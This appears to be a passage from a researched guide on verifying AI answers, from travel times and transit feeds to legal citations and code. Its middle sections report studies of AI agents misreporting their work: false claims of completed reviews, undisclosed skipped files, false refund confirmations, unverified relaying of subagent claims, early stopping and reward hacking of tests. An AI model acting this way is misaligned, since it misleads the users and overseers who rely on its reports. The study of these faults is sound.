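The table compares each remedy with the alternative tested in the same trial. Percentages in different rows are not comparable because the tasks differ too much.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a specific weakness (Boston University) | Not reported; more checking of summaries, not of mathematics | Not reported | A short message |
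| Text on ChatGPT's limits (Puppart and Aru) | No significant change | More | Reading time |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking to see the answer (Buçinca and colleagues) | 48%, against 64% | About 33%, against 28% | Delay and lower ratings |
| Looking for assumptions in a plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | Lowest of four groups, but not significantly below no exercise | No significant difference | An extra step, with no measurable extra workload |
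| Three retrieved paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | 19%, against 26% with the full article | 16%, against 9% | 13 seconds faster than the article |
| AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | 60%, against 26% with the full article | 2%, against 9% | 20 seconds faster than the article |
| First-person hedges (cited by Irons and colleagues) | Not given; overall accuracy rose | Not given | Lower trust in the AI |
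| Discussion with a persuasive chatbot (Rani and colleagues) | Not measured, as the chatbot was nearly always right | Not measured directly | Up to nine exchanges per item, and no lasting gain in skill |

Payment with immediate feedback, which Shaw and Nave tested on puzzles, reduced both kinds of error but is hard to offer outside a laboratory.

### Why people prefer the aids that mislead them

People often give higher ratings to interfaces that protect them less from errors. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* rated the AI explanation significantly more useful than the full article, and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when they had the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found the same pattern with their forcing designs. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably choose the one that lets the most errors through.

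A user notices the extra half minute but usually doesn't find out about the error it prevented. In the trial by Irons and colleagues, average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups, although one group missed 60% of the errors. Without feedback, people can judge their accuracy by little except how easy the task felt.

The conflict isn't inevitable. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred the what-if exercise, and one preferred no exercise. People may accept some friction when it helps them with a task they find hard. But the interviewees were paid for an hour with a researcher present, and might feel differently if they had to do the exercises repeatedly at work. In the online trial, people rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did no better than looking for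 assumptions alone.

### When a remedy makes people distrust right answers

If a remedy raises the share of wrong answers that people catch by $a$, and the share of right answers that they reject by $b$, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when the AI's error rate is above

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With the forcing designs, people found the right ingredient 19 points more often when the AI was wrong and about 5 points less often when it was right, so forcing helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so forcing came out barely ahead. Choosing paragraphs over the AI explanation helps overall only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong, and in that trial 30% were. Error rates this high make remedies look better than they would with a more accurate AI.

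If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the trial by Irons and colleagues, people with the paragraphs would misjudge about 16 of every 100 answers, nearly always by rejecting correct ones. People with the explanation would misjudge about five, the same as someone who accepted every answer without checking.

The comparison changes when the two mistakes have different costs. If accepting a wrong departure time costs $300 and rejecting a right one costs a dollar's worth of time at the operator's website, the same 100 answers cost about $305 with the paragraphs and $894 with the explanation, so the extra distrust is well worth having. But the $1 figure applies only if a traveller who rejects the chatbot's time then looks it up. One who rejects a correct 16:30 and guesses 17:30 instead will still miss the departure and have to walk down the mountain in the dark.

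## AI systems that check their own work, or say they did

An AI system can do some of the checking itself. Many agents can open web pages and run programs, so an agent could read the ropeway operator's page before giving the time of the last descent. The traveller would then not have to check the page, as long as the agent actually opened it and reported the time correctly.

An AI system that checks its own work can fail in three ways. It may answer from memory when it could have looked up the answer. It may report a check it never ran or misreport the result of a real one, as GPT-5 did when it reported an 81-minute journey in London as 23 minutes. Or it may pass on another agent's claim as established fact. These faults have different remedies. Requiring a chatbot to search could help if it is answering from memory, but not if it opens the right page and then misreports what is there. If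 a second agent did the search, the first needs to see the page itself, not just the second agent's summary.

### What each check compares

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a small program that shows the last descent from Mount Misen for any date. The agent could check its work in at least five ways.

| Check | How it works | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The model gets its own answer back and looks for mistakes | The program shows 16:30 but its instructions mention 17:30 | An outdated time that appears throughout |
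| Running the program | A computer executes the code, often with tests that compare its output with an expected result | A crash on 29 February | A wrong time that the test also expects |
| Querying the source | The agent opens the operator's page and compares the times | A 17:30 descent from the 2013 guide | Wind that stops the ropeway that afternoon |
| Asking a second model | Another model reviews the work | A slip that the second model wouldn't make | An outdated time that both models learned |
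| Formal proof | A program checks every logical step from stated assumptions to a stated conclusion | A date on which the program departs from its timetable | An outdated timetable among the assumptions |

Only querying the source provides new information from the operator. Running the program gives excellent evidence of how it behaves, but a test is reliable only if its expected result is correct. If the agent wrote both the program and the test, it may have put the same wrong time, such as 17:30, in both, and the test would still pass.

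### Re-reading without new information

People first hoped that models could check their work by re-reading it, which is easy and needs no tools. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model tries to correct an answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that performance also dropped when a user merely challenged the model's answer. One explanation is that the models of the time couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases; *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites this explanation from other research.

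A review can lower accuracy because it may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a review fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones (invented numbers). If 20% of the answers were wrong, accuracy rises by 2 points. If only 5% were wrong, it falls by more than 3 points, because there are more right answers to spoil. The break-even error rate is about 14%, using the same formula as for remedies that make people distrust right answers. For a review to help a more accurate model, it therefore has to spoil a smaller share of the right answers.

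The 2023 results concern models that are now obsolete. Many current models reason at length before they answer, but this doesn't guarantee that they check anything. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks. Among the eight model families, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, presented the highest share of its failures as successes (79%), and in its written reasoning it tended to argue that the task was complete instead of verifying it. In Song's test of planted errors, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found fewer than half of the errors. Newer models may well be better at spotting arithmetic mistakes, but a model can't find out that a ropeway has changed its hours by re-reading its own work.

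### False claims in real work reports

When an agent finishes a programming task, it usually writes a short report of what it did, and the developer may read little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports with logs of the agents' work, using SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They counted a claim as *unfaithful* if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

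The share of individual claims that were unfaithful was lower. The team also built a detector, and its published accuracy scores imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in that test, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

Unreliable claims by AI agents about their own work differ greatly in how much harm they could do. In one case, an agent added four to-do files to a list of six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined an older version of the program. A developer could dismiss the first error as minor, but might have relied on the second report and told customers that the fix was live.

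Some agents also stated technical rules from memory when they could have tested them. One explained a missing message by claiming that a tool called Fractor never prints it in a trial run. The user then produced a trial run that contained the message.

Yang, He and colleagues sorted by type 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Sometimes the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done", but the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a line that said it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but a later run showed that it could appear alongside errors.

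After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort the problem out, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes on it. The median was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. Neither figure includes the time users spent finding the problem or thinking between messages.

The 37% figure comes from developers who had agreed to publish their logs and worked on public code, so companies may see a different rate. The breakdown of admitted claims is more biased, because it leaves out every false claim that no user noticed. Users are much more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that an explanation of a past crash is wrong.

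### Reviews that skipped some of the files

Logs from ordinary work can't show how often an agent skips part of a job that it could have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files were together short enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

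The team defined *overclaiming* as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it didn't do, regardless of intent. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results included even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs (about 55% of all runs), the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

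The table shows the eight proprietary models, with all figures as shares of each model's runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap undisclosed | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
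| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims least often, but it left gaps undisclosed in more than half of its runs, so its reports were misleading 62% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5. Gemini's figures cover only two of the five jobs because it refused the other three.

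The files contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, and runs that admitted a gap missed 77%. An honest report was therefore no sign of better work, but it let the reader know the review was unfinished and ask for the rest. Even runs that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, and some of those runs had read fewer than half of the lines.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The tested models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison between models is more useful than the overall rate, though designing the jobs on Claude Opus may have put the Claude models at a disadvantage.

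Stopping early is a separate problem from misreporting, because an agent that stops early and says so hasn't misled anyone. A Russian news article on Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), reports that the model ended 63% of medium-difficulty research sessions without running the experiment. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. The figures don't show how often the model reported that it had stopped early.

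### Claims of success to customers

A false claim of success does more harm when the person reading it has no log to check. In Advani's customer-service simulations, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed no refund. Advani calls this *false success*, and it made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks.

However, most runs succeeded. Across all tasks, 8,146 runs succeeded and 616 ended in false success. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That figure matters to a customer who reads "your refund has been processed", while a company trying to find out why its agents fail would look at the share of failures.

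In a third set of tasks, on telecom problems, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and false success accounted for only 3% of failures. Perhaps agents claim success less often when someone else can see the result, or a customer who says "it still doesn't work" stops the conversation from ending on a false claim. Telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani wants more tests of this kind before attributing the low rate to the customer's access.

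### When one agent reports another's work

Agents can hand parts of a job to other agents, called *subagents*, and combine their results. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited it in the rest. With subagents, more of the reviews touched every file, but reports on incomplete reviews failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often with subagents than without them, while the GPT models did about equally badly either way.

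One likely reason is that the main agent usually receives a summary and doesn't see which files a subagent skipped. If the summary leaves out a gap, the final report will too. The team quotes Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The Delaware lawyer made a similar mistake when he left his citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

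An agent that resumes a long task often starts from notes left by an earlier session. If the notes wrongly record a step as finished, the later agent has no reason to repeat it, and the error becomes harder to find with each session.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own rules forbid most of this conduct. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes doing careful work when nobody will check it and being honest about what it did and didn't do. By default, the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from misleading users, whether through false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises how Anthropic applied its standard to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, by testing whether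 it was truthful, expressed appropriate uncertainty and avoided creating false impressions through framing.

By these standards, failing to disclose a gap can be a fault even when every sentence in the report is true. "All clean" also fails the framing test because it presents a completed run as a clean result.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that models break their developers' rules because of the rewards used in training. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell finished work from a false claim of it, and may prefer the false claim to an honest report of a gap. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older o3 model, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have had an effect, because the reviews were long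 but possible, and a model that had learned to admit it couldn't do an impossible task might still not admit that it had skipped a tedious one. Smyth's team didn't test their explanation, which would require a training experiment.

### Comparing a report with its log

A second model could check the report before anyone relies on it. Yang, He and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra. When they simply gave it a report and the log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found about 289 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 78 false alarms. Their own tool, FaithDetector, uses the same model to check the claims one at a time for faults the team had found in earlier cases. It found about 421, with 42 false alarms.

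Checking the claims one by one probably helped, though the test didn't separate its effect from that of the list of known faults. The true detection rate may be lower than 87%, because the team's annotations could share errors with the detector, as the team acknowledges.

Advani had much less success with five older models as judges. He measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with a full description of what the task required. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to rate a task as complete, whether or not it was. Those judges had to assess the whole task. Matching single claims with log entries, as FaithDetector did, is easier and gives wording less influence.

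Checking a report against the log also can't show whether the source was right, however good the model is. If an agent opens the 2013 guide to Mount Misen and reports that the guide gives 17:30, the log will show that the agent reported the guide accurately, but only the operator can confirm the time.

### What a passed test shows

Agents often cite passing tests as evidence that their work is finished. Tests only approximate the real system, so they can accept faulty work or reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for AI programming, contains 500 problems from real software projects and counts a problem as solved when the repaired program passes its tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems alone make up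 about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It later reported broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

Those tests failed working programs, but tests can also pass broken ones. Other researchers have found incorrect repairs that SWE-bench counted as solved. Tests in ordinary projects have the same weakness, and few companies audit them as closely as OpenAI audited a famous benchmark.

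An agent may also exploit flaws in a test to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which looked for this behaviour in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates may not carry over to everyday programming, but the differences are so large that "all tests passed" is much better evidence of a completed task from some models than from others.

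An AI system may run a sound test and report the pass honestly, yet draw a conclusion the test doesn't support. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin for a program called OpenCode and tested it with a mock client, a simple substitute for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should now start normally. When the user tried it in OpenCode, it hung. The test result was accurate, but the agent hadn't tested the plugin in OpenCode itself.

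### Formal proof

Formal proof removes one large source of doubt. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both a statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, however convincing it looks, so it hardly matters whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 unless the author chooses another type of number. A theorem about differences can then mean something the author didn't intend. It is worse if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction and Lean will accept the proof. A reader should also check that the author hasn't added the hard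 part as an axiom instead of proving it. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

How much work this leaves depends on the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

for any whole number $n$ above 2. The proof is enormous, but a mathematician can compare a formal version of that line with the original in minutes. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that 1,000 agents converted an existing proof into a form a computer can check, so the feat was one of translation and not of discovery. A new theorem that relies on a dozen new definitions would take much longer to confirm, since a mistake in any definition changes what the theorem means.

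OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contains 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of them have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, rather than following the whole argument, as someone must do for the other results.

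Outside mathematics, a proof is only as reliable as its description of the world. A programmer could prove that the Mount Misen program shows the timetable's last descent for every possible date. But if the program used the outdated 2013 timetable, it would still show 17:30, even though the proof was valid.

### Working code and unanswered questions

Some work has no test or proof that settles whether it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The team calls this method a *shadow evaluation*.

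The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. An automated check could have confirmed that the code ran and the experiments finished, but it would have missed that the experiments didn't answer the questions.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But they also knew the questions better than any outside reviewer would. The paper reasonably argues that the usual alternative, blind review by overstretched peers, is a noisy measure.

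A model's own opinion of its research is unlikely to be an adequate check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise. The company judged Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it tended to overrate small variations on existing work. Asking such a model whether its result is new would be a weak check, even if it had carried out every step correctly.

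### What a model's report should contain

Readers of a useful report can see what each claim is based on. Yang, He and colleagues propose that an agent state the version of the work, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything it has left unverified. In their rewrite of the report on the plugin, they state that it started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client and add, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The successful test is still reported, and the user can see what to try next. Nobody has yet tested whether reports like this lead people to make better decisions.

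A specific correction is more useful than a vague warning. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, didn't have it. To correct this well, the agent would name the button and keep its claim about the other six. If it had withdrawn the whole claim, or warned that some places might be incomplete, the user would have had to inspect all seven. Developers who penalise only false claims could end up training models to retract or hedge in this way.

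The report should also give the date and time of the check, because a result can go out of date within hours. A link to the page or log lets the reader confirm that the check took place. For the ropeway, a good answer might read: "The operator's hours page lists the last descent at 16:30. I opened that page at 09:10 today. I haven't checked whether the ropeway is running this afternoon."

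## How to check an AI result, step by step

An AI answer usually contains more claims than anyone has time to look up, so the first step is to choose which ones to check. The full procedure has seven steps and takes a few minutes for a single departure time.

1. Pick out the claims on which the action depends. A claim belongs on the list if the person would act differently on learning that it was false. When a mistake would cost less than the lookup, the claim can stay unchecked.
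2. Name the system or record that settles each claim, before searching for anything. Someone who searches first may stop at the first page that agrees with the AI. Naming the record first also reveals the cases in which there isn't one.
3. Open that record directly instead of asking the model what is in it. GPT-5 had a tool that queried Google Maps, and it still gave a traveller 23 minutes for an 81-minute journey.
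4. Compare field by field. A departure time can be real and belong to the opposite direction, and a reader who only asks whether the answer looks about right will miss that.
5. Confirm the date of the record and the conditions under which it holds. The 2013 guide to Mount Misen was an official record, but of another year's timetable.
6. Write down what was compared, with which version of the record, and when. Another person can then reuse the check, and can see which fields nobody looked at.
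7. If no check is possible, change the action so that an error costs less. A traveller who can't confirm the last bus can take the one before it.

### The last bus on a public holiday

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last number 17 bus to Downtown runs on Thursday 4 July 2024, a US public holiday. The chatbot answers that it leaves 5 Av/53 St at 23:40 and that the ride takes 15 minutes. The route, the stop and the holiday rules come from *Base*, a page of sample data in the GTFS documentation, but the last departures are invented.

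The traveller doesn't need to check the length of the ride, because it makes no difference whether the bus takes 15 minutes or 20. The stop, the direction, the day's service and the time all matter, and the traveller can check them in the operator's timetable for 4 July. The operator's live notices show whether anything has changed since.

| Field | Chatbot's answer | Operator's record |
|---|---|---|
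| Stop | 5 Av/53 St | Southwest corner of the junction (`stops.txt`) |
| Direction | Downtown | "Downtown" on the front of the bus (`trips.txt`) |
| Service calendar | Thursday, so weekday service | Weekend service (`calendar_dates.txt`) |
| Last departure | 23:40 | 22:10 (`stop_times.txt`) |
| Live notices | None mentioned | No alert for the 17 so far |

The corner matters because a junction often has a separate stop for each direction, sometimes under the same name. The sign on the bus is a better guide to its direction than the feed's direction code. In *Routes, stops, and trips*, another page of the documentation, Calgary's MAX Orange buses have code 0 towards Saddletowne and code 1 towards Brentwood, but the numbers are arbitrary. A program or chatbot that takes 0 to mean "towards the centre" will be right for some routes and wrong for others.

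The chatbot got the service calendar wrong. The sample operator runs its weekday service from Monday to Friday throughout July, but two rows in `calendar_dates.txt` override this for the holiday. One removes the weekday service on 4 July (code 2), and the other adds the weekend service (code 1). The 23:40 bus does run on the other Thursdays in July, so a traveller who checked the weekday timetable would have found it. On the holiday, that traveller would reach the stop at 23:30, 80 minutes after the last bus had left.

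The operator's journey planner gives the same result if the traveller changes the date from today to 4 July. If buses run after midnight, the traveller also has to work out which night they mean, because a bus at 00:20 on 4 July is part of Wednesday's service and one at 00:20 on 5 July is part of the holiday's.

The operator's own data may also be unreliable for holidays. The GTFS specification doesn't plainly require operators to include holiday service, according to evansiroky's *Within the spec documentation, explicitly call out that holiday information should be included*, a proposal to amend it. The proposal cites research by Caltrans, California's transport department, which found that some agencies were confused about how to include holidays. If an operator leaves out the two rows for 4 July, a journey planner will show ordinary weekday times.

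Google's *Check for validation warnings* also describes an error in which an operator adds the weekend service but forgets to remove the weekday one. The planner would then list both, and the last bus listed, at 23:40, would not be running. Both faults make the planner show the same wrong time as the chatbot, so the planner alone is a weaker check on a holiday than on an ordinary Thursday.

A sentence on the operator's website, such as "weekend service on 4 July", is a useful second record because staff often write it separately from the data file. Caltrans' *California Transit Data Guidelines* (2024) put new emphasis on making websites and data feeds agree, and added detail on holiday service. If the website and the data file disagree, the traveller should plan on the earlier time or phone the operator.

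The next step is to check that the timetable is current. If an operator hasn't published a new timetable, the journey-planning app Transit keeps showing the expired one for another month so that users always see some schedule. A traveller may therefore see times that the operator never confirmed for that date. The operator's own timetable normally has a start and end date, and the holiday should fall between them.

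Live notices can include changes that are missing from the timetable. Under the rules quoted in *When to Use GTFS Schedule vs Realtime*, operators should put a change in the timetable if they know of it more than seven days ahead, and otherwise announce it in the live feed. They should also generally wait until the last seven days before a planned change to issue an alert about it. The absence of an alert two weeks before the holiday is therefore weak evidence that nothing will change, and a traveller should check again before setting out.

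Even then, a notice takes time to appear. In one of the guide's examples, a power cut closes a station at 16:45 and the operator posts the alert at 17:15, so the live feed shows nothing wrong for half an hour. According to the guide, many agencies also can't consistently produce good live data, so the absence of an alert from one of them is hardly evidence that service is normal.

The note at the end can be one line: "17 to Downtown, southwest corner of 5 Av/53 St, last bus 22:10 on 4 July, from the operator's holiday timetable, opened 3 July at 18:00; look at alerts before leaving." If the website is down and nobody answers the phone, the traveller can aim for a bus at nine o'clock or plan to take a taxi. Asking the chatbot again would be easier, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of missing the last bus.

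### A table of stop times for an app

A developer with thousands of times to check can't go through each one like this. Suppose an AI system has rewritten an operator's feed for a new app, with new stop names and trip numbers. The resulting `stop_times.txt` file has 20,000 rows covering 40 routes (invented figures). The app will show these times to passengers, who may act on any of them.

The developer should first run the file, with the rest of the new feed, through a *validator*, a program that tests whether data follows the rules of its format. Google's *Feed validation and reporting* separates errors, which keep a feed off Google Maps until the operator fixes them, from warnings, which somebody has to look into. A trip that refers to a service the calendar doesn't define is an error. Warnings cover problems such as a stop in the middle of the ocean, a timetable too tight for the distance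 between two stops, or a transfer that would require passengers to walk faster than two metres per second. These tests take little effort and find faults that would otherwise waste the time of whoever compares the rows by hand.

A file can pass all of a validator's checks and still be false, because the validator compares the data only with the format's rules and other parts of the same feed, not with the actual buses. For example, in GTFS a night bus that leaves at 1:35 a.m. is listed as 25:35:00 on the previous day's service. npaun quotes this example from the specification in *stop_times.txt*. An AI system that treats the time as an error and changes it to 01:35:00 moves the bus 24 hours earlier. If it does the same to every stop on the trip, the times still run in order and the speeds stay normal, so the file remains valid. The app will then show Saturday night's bus at 1:35 on Saturday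 morning instead of 1:35 on Sunday morning.

An AI system can also leave out a trip. A missing trip leaves no faulty row for the validator to find. Google's validator does warn about stops that no vehicle serves, though, so it may reveal that a whole route is missing.

Google asks operators to publish valid data, not just a valid feed. Caltrans counts a clean validator report towards its minimum threshold, but judges accuracy through a grading scheme in which people compare the feed with the rider information on the transit agency's website. Devunuri and Lehe, who found a Dallas bus drawn along the wrong street, caution that some severe errors are found only when a person investigates.

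The factual check therefore means comparing the output with the operator's feed. If the AI had kept the operator's trip numbers, a short program could compare all 20,000 rows, which is better than any sample. The developer should first enter a few wrong times on purpose and confirm that the program reports them, particularly if an AI wrote the program. When the trip numbers no longer match, a person may have to pair each row with its trip in the feed by hand, so a random sample is more practical.

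### How many rows to compare

If a share $e$ of the rows is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen rows are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. The developer wants to know how large $e$ could be before a clean sample becomes a surprise. Taking "surprise" to mean a chance of 5% or less,

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In statistics, the *rule of three* gives $3/n$ as the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

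| Rows compared, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as | Wrong rows in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

If all 60 sampled rows are correct, the table may be perfect, but the sample can't rule out errors in 5% of the table, or about a thousand rows. At a minute per row (a guess), checking 60 rows takes an hour and checking 300 takes five, so the developer has to decide whether a tighter limit on the error rate is worth another four hours.

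If the sample contains one error, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 rows. The error's cause usually matters more than the new bound. A developer who finds one night bus at 01:35:00 should look for others with the same fault, correct them all and then draw a new sample. The old rows can't test the corrected file, because the developer already knows they are right.

The arithmetic also works only if every row had the same chance of selection. A stop-times file usually lists one trip after another, so its first 300 rows might cover a dozen trips on a single route. Picking rows with a random number generator gives each one the same chance, unlike asking the AI system to suggest them.

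By checking a sample of rows from the AI's table, the developer can find false departures but not trips that the AI left out. To find those, the developer needs to draw a second sample from the operator's feed and look for each of its trips in the AI's table.

### When the errors come by route

AI errors in a timetable probably won't be spread evenly, because one misunderstanding can affect every trip on a route. Suppose the AI has swapped the two directions of a route that accounts for 50 of the 20,000 rows. A random sample of 60 rows will miss that route 86% of the time ($0.9975^{60}$). The bound of 5% would still be correct for the table as a whole, even though every row for that route would be wrong.

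Comparing many rows on a few routes doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could check 50 rows on each of six randomly chosen routes, find no errors in 300 rows and claim an error rate of at most 1%. But if each route is either entirely right or entirely wrong, all 50 rows on a route give the same result, so the developer has only six observations. If 14 of the 40 routes were wrong, a random sample of six would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

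Sampling by route means taking at least one row from every route. A better sample includes one row from each combination of route, direction and service calendar. With 40 routes, two directions and three calendars (weekday, Saturday, and Sunday or holiday), that makes 240 rows. One row per combination will expose any combination in which every row is wrong, but it will miss half of the combinations in which only half the rows are wrong.

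The last departure is a good row to choose from each combination, because an error there hurts passengers most. It is also where times above 24:00:00 appear. But last departures aren't typical of the table, so the developer still needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Google's validation report also gives operators randomly generated requests for directions between pairs of stops, which they can use to test the routing. These requests cover whole journeys, including transfers, so they can expose faults that don't appear in any single row.

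### A legal citation and a program

To check a legal citation, a lawyer compares it with the court's own opinion. The first check is that the case exists and that its name, court, year and page number all match. The lawyer then checks the quotation and what the court decided. Checking the decision takes longest because a sentence quoted word for word may come from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument, so the lawyer has to read enough of the opinion to see whose view it is.

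The lawyer should also find out whether a later court has overruled the decision, which is the equivalent of checking the timetable's date. The note should give the page that supports the claim, so a colleague can find it in a minute. If the opinion isn't available before the deadline, the lawyer can leave the case out.

You can check a program by running it, but only if you know what the result should be. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, used a real error that running the code didn't reveal. Someone had asked an AI assistant how many items bought in November were returned. The question was about distinct products, but the assistant's code added up the units. The code ran without trouble and produced a plausible number.

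A small made-up case would have exposed this. If buyers returned four units of one product and one of another, the right answer is 2, but the assistant's code gives 5. The tester has to choose the numbers carefully, because if buyers had returned one unit of each product, the code would also have given 2 and the test would have passed. A person, not the AI that wrote the program, should also work out the expected answer.

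Scientists often write code to explore data, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and so don't know in advance what a correct result looks like. They can still test the code by running it on ten rows and adding those up by hand. This test won't reveal problems that occur only in the full data, such as misspelled names or missing dates. To catch those, the scientist could rerun the code on an earlier dataset whose result someone has already confirmed.

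### What 22 analysts checked first

Gu and colleagues also observed what professionals do when nobody gives them a procedure. They asked 22 people who analyse data at one large software company to judge whether an AI assistant's analyses were right. Participants could read the assistant's explanation and code, and open the original data, the intermediate tables and the result.

In 41 of 52 attempts, people began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. When they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, they tended to turn to the data and ask whether it made sense, though they did so in only 17 of 31 cases.

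Participants often suspected a mistake because of their general knowledge. One analyst thought 2,800 flights in a day sounded like a lot, and another knew that *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film. Someone else noticed that a list of the best-rated Nivea products left out the brand "Nivea Men", and filtered the original table to confirm the omission. Participants often found mistakes faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions, such as what a column headed "2021" contained.

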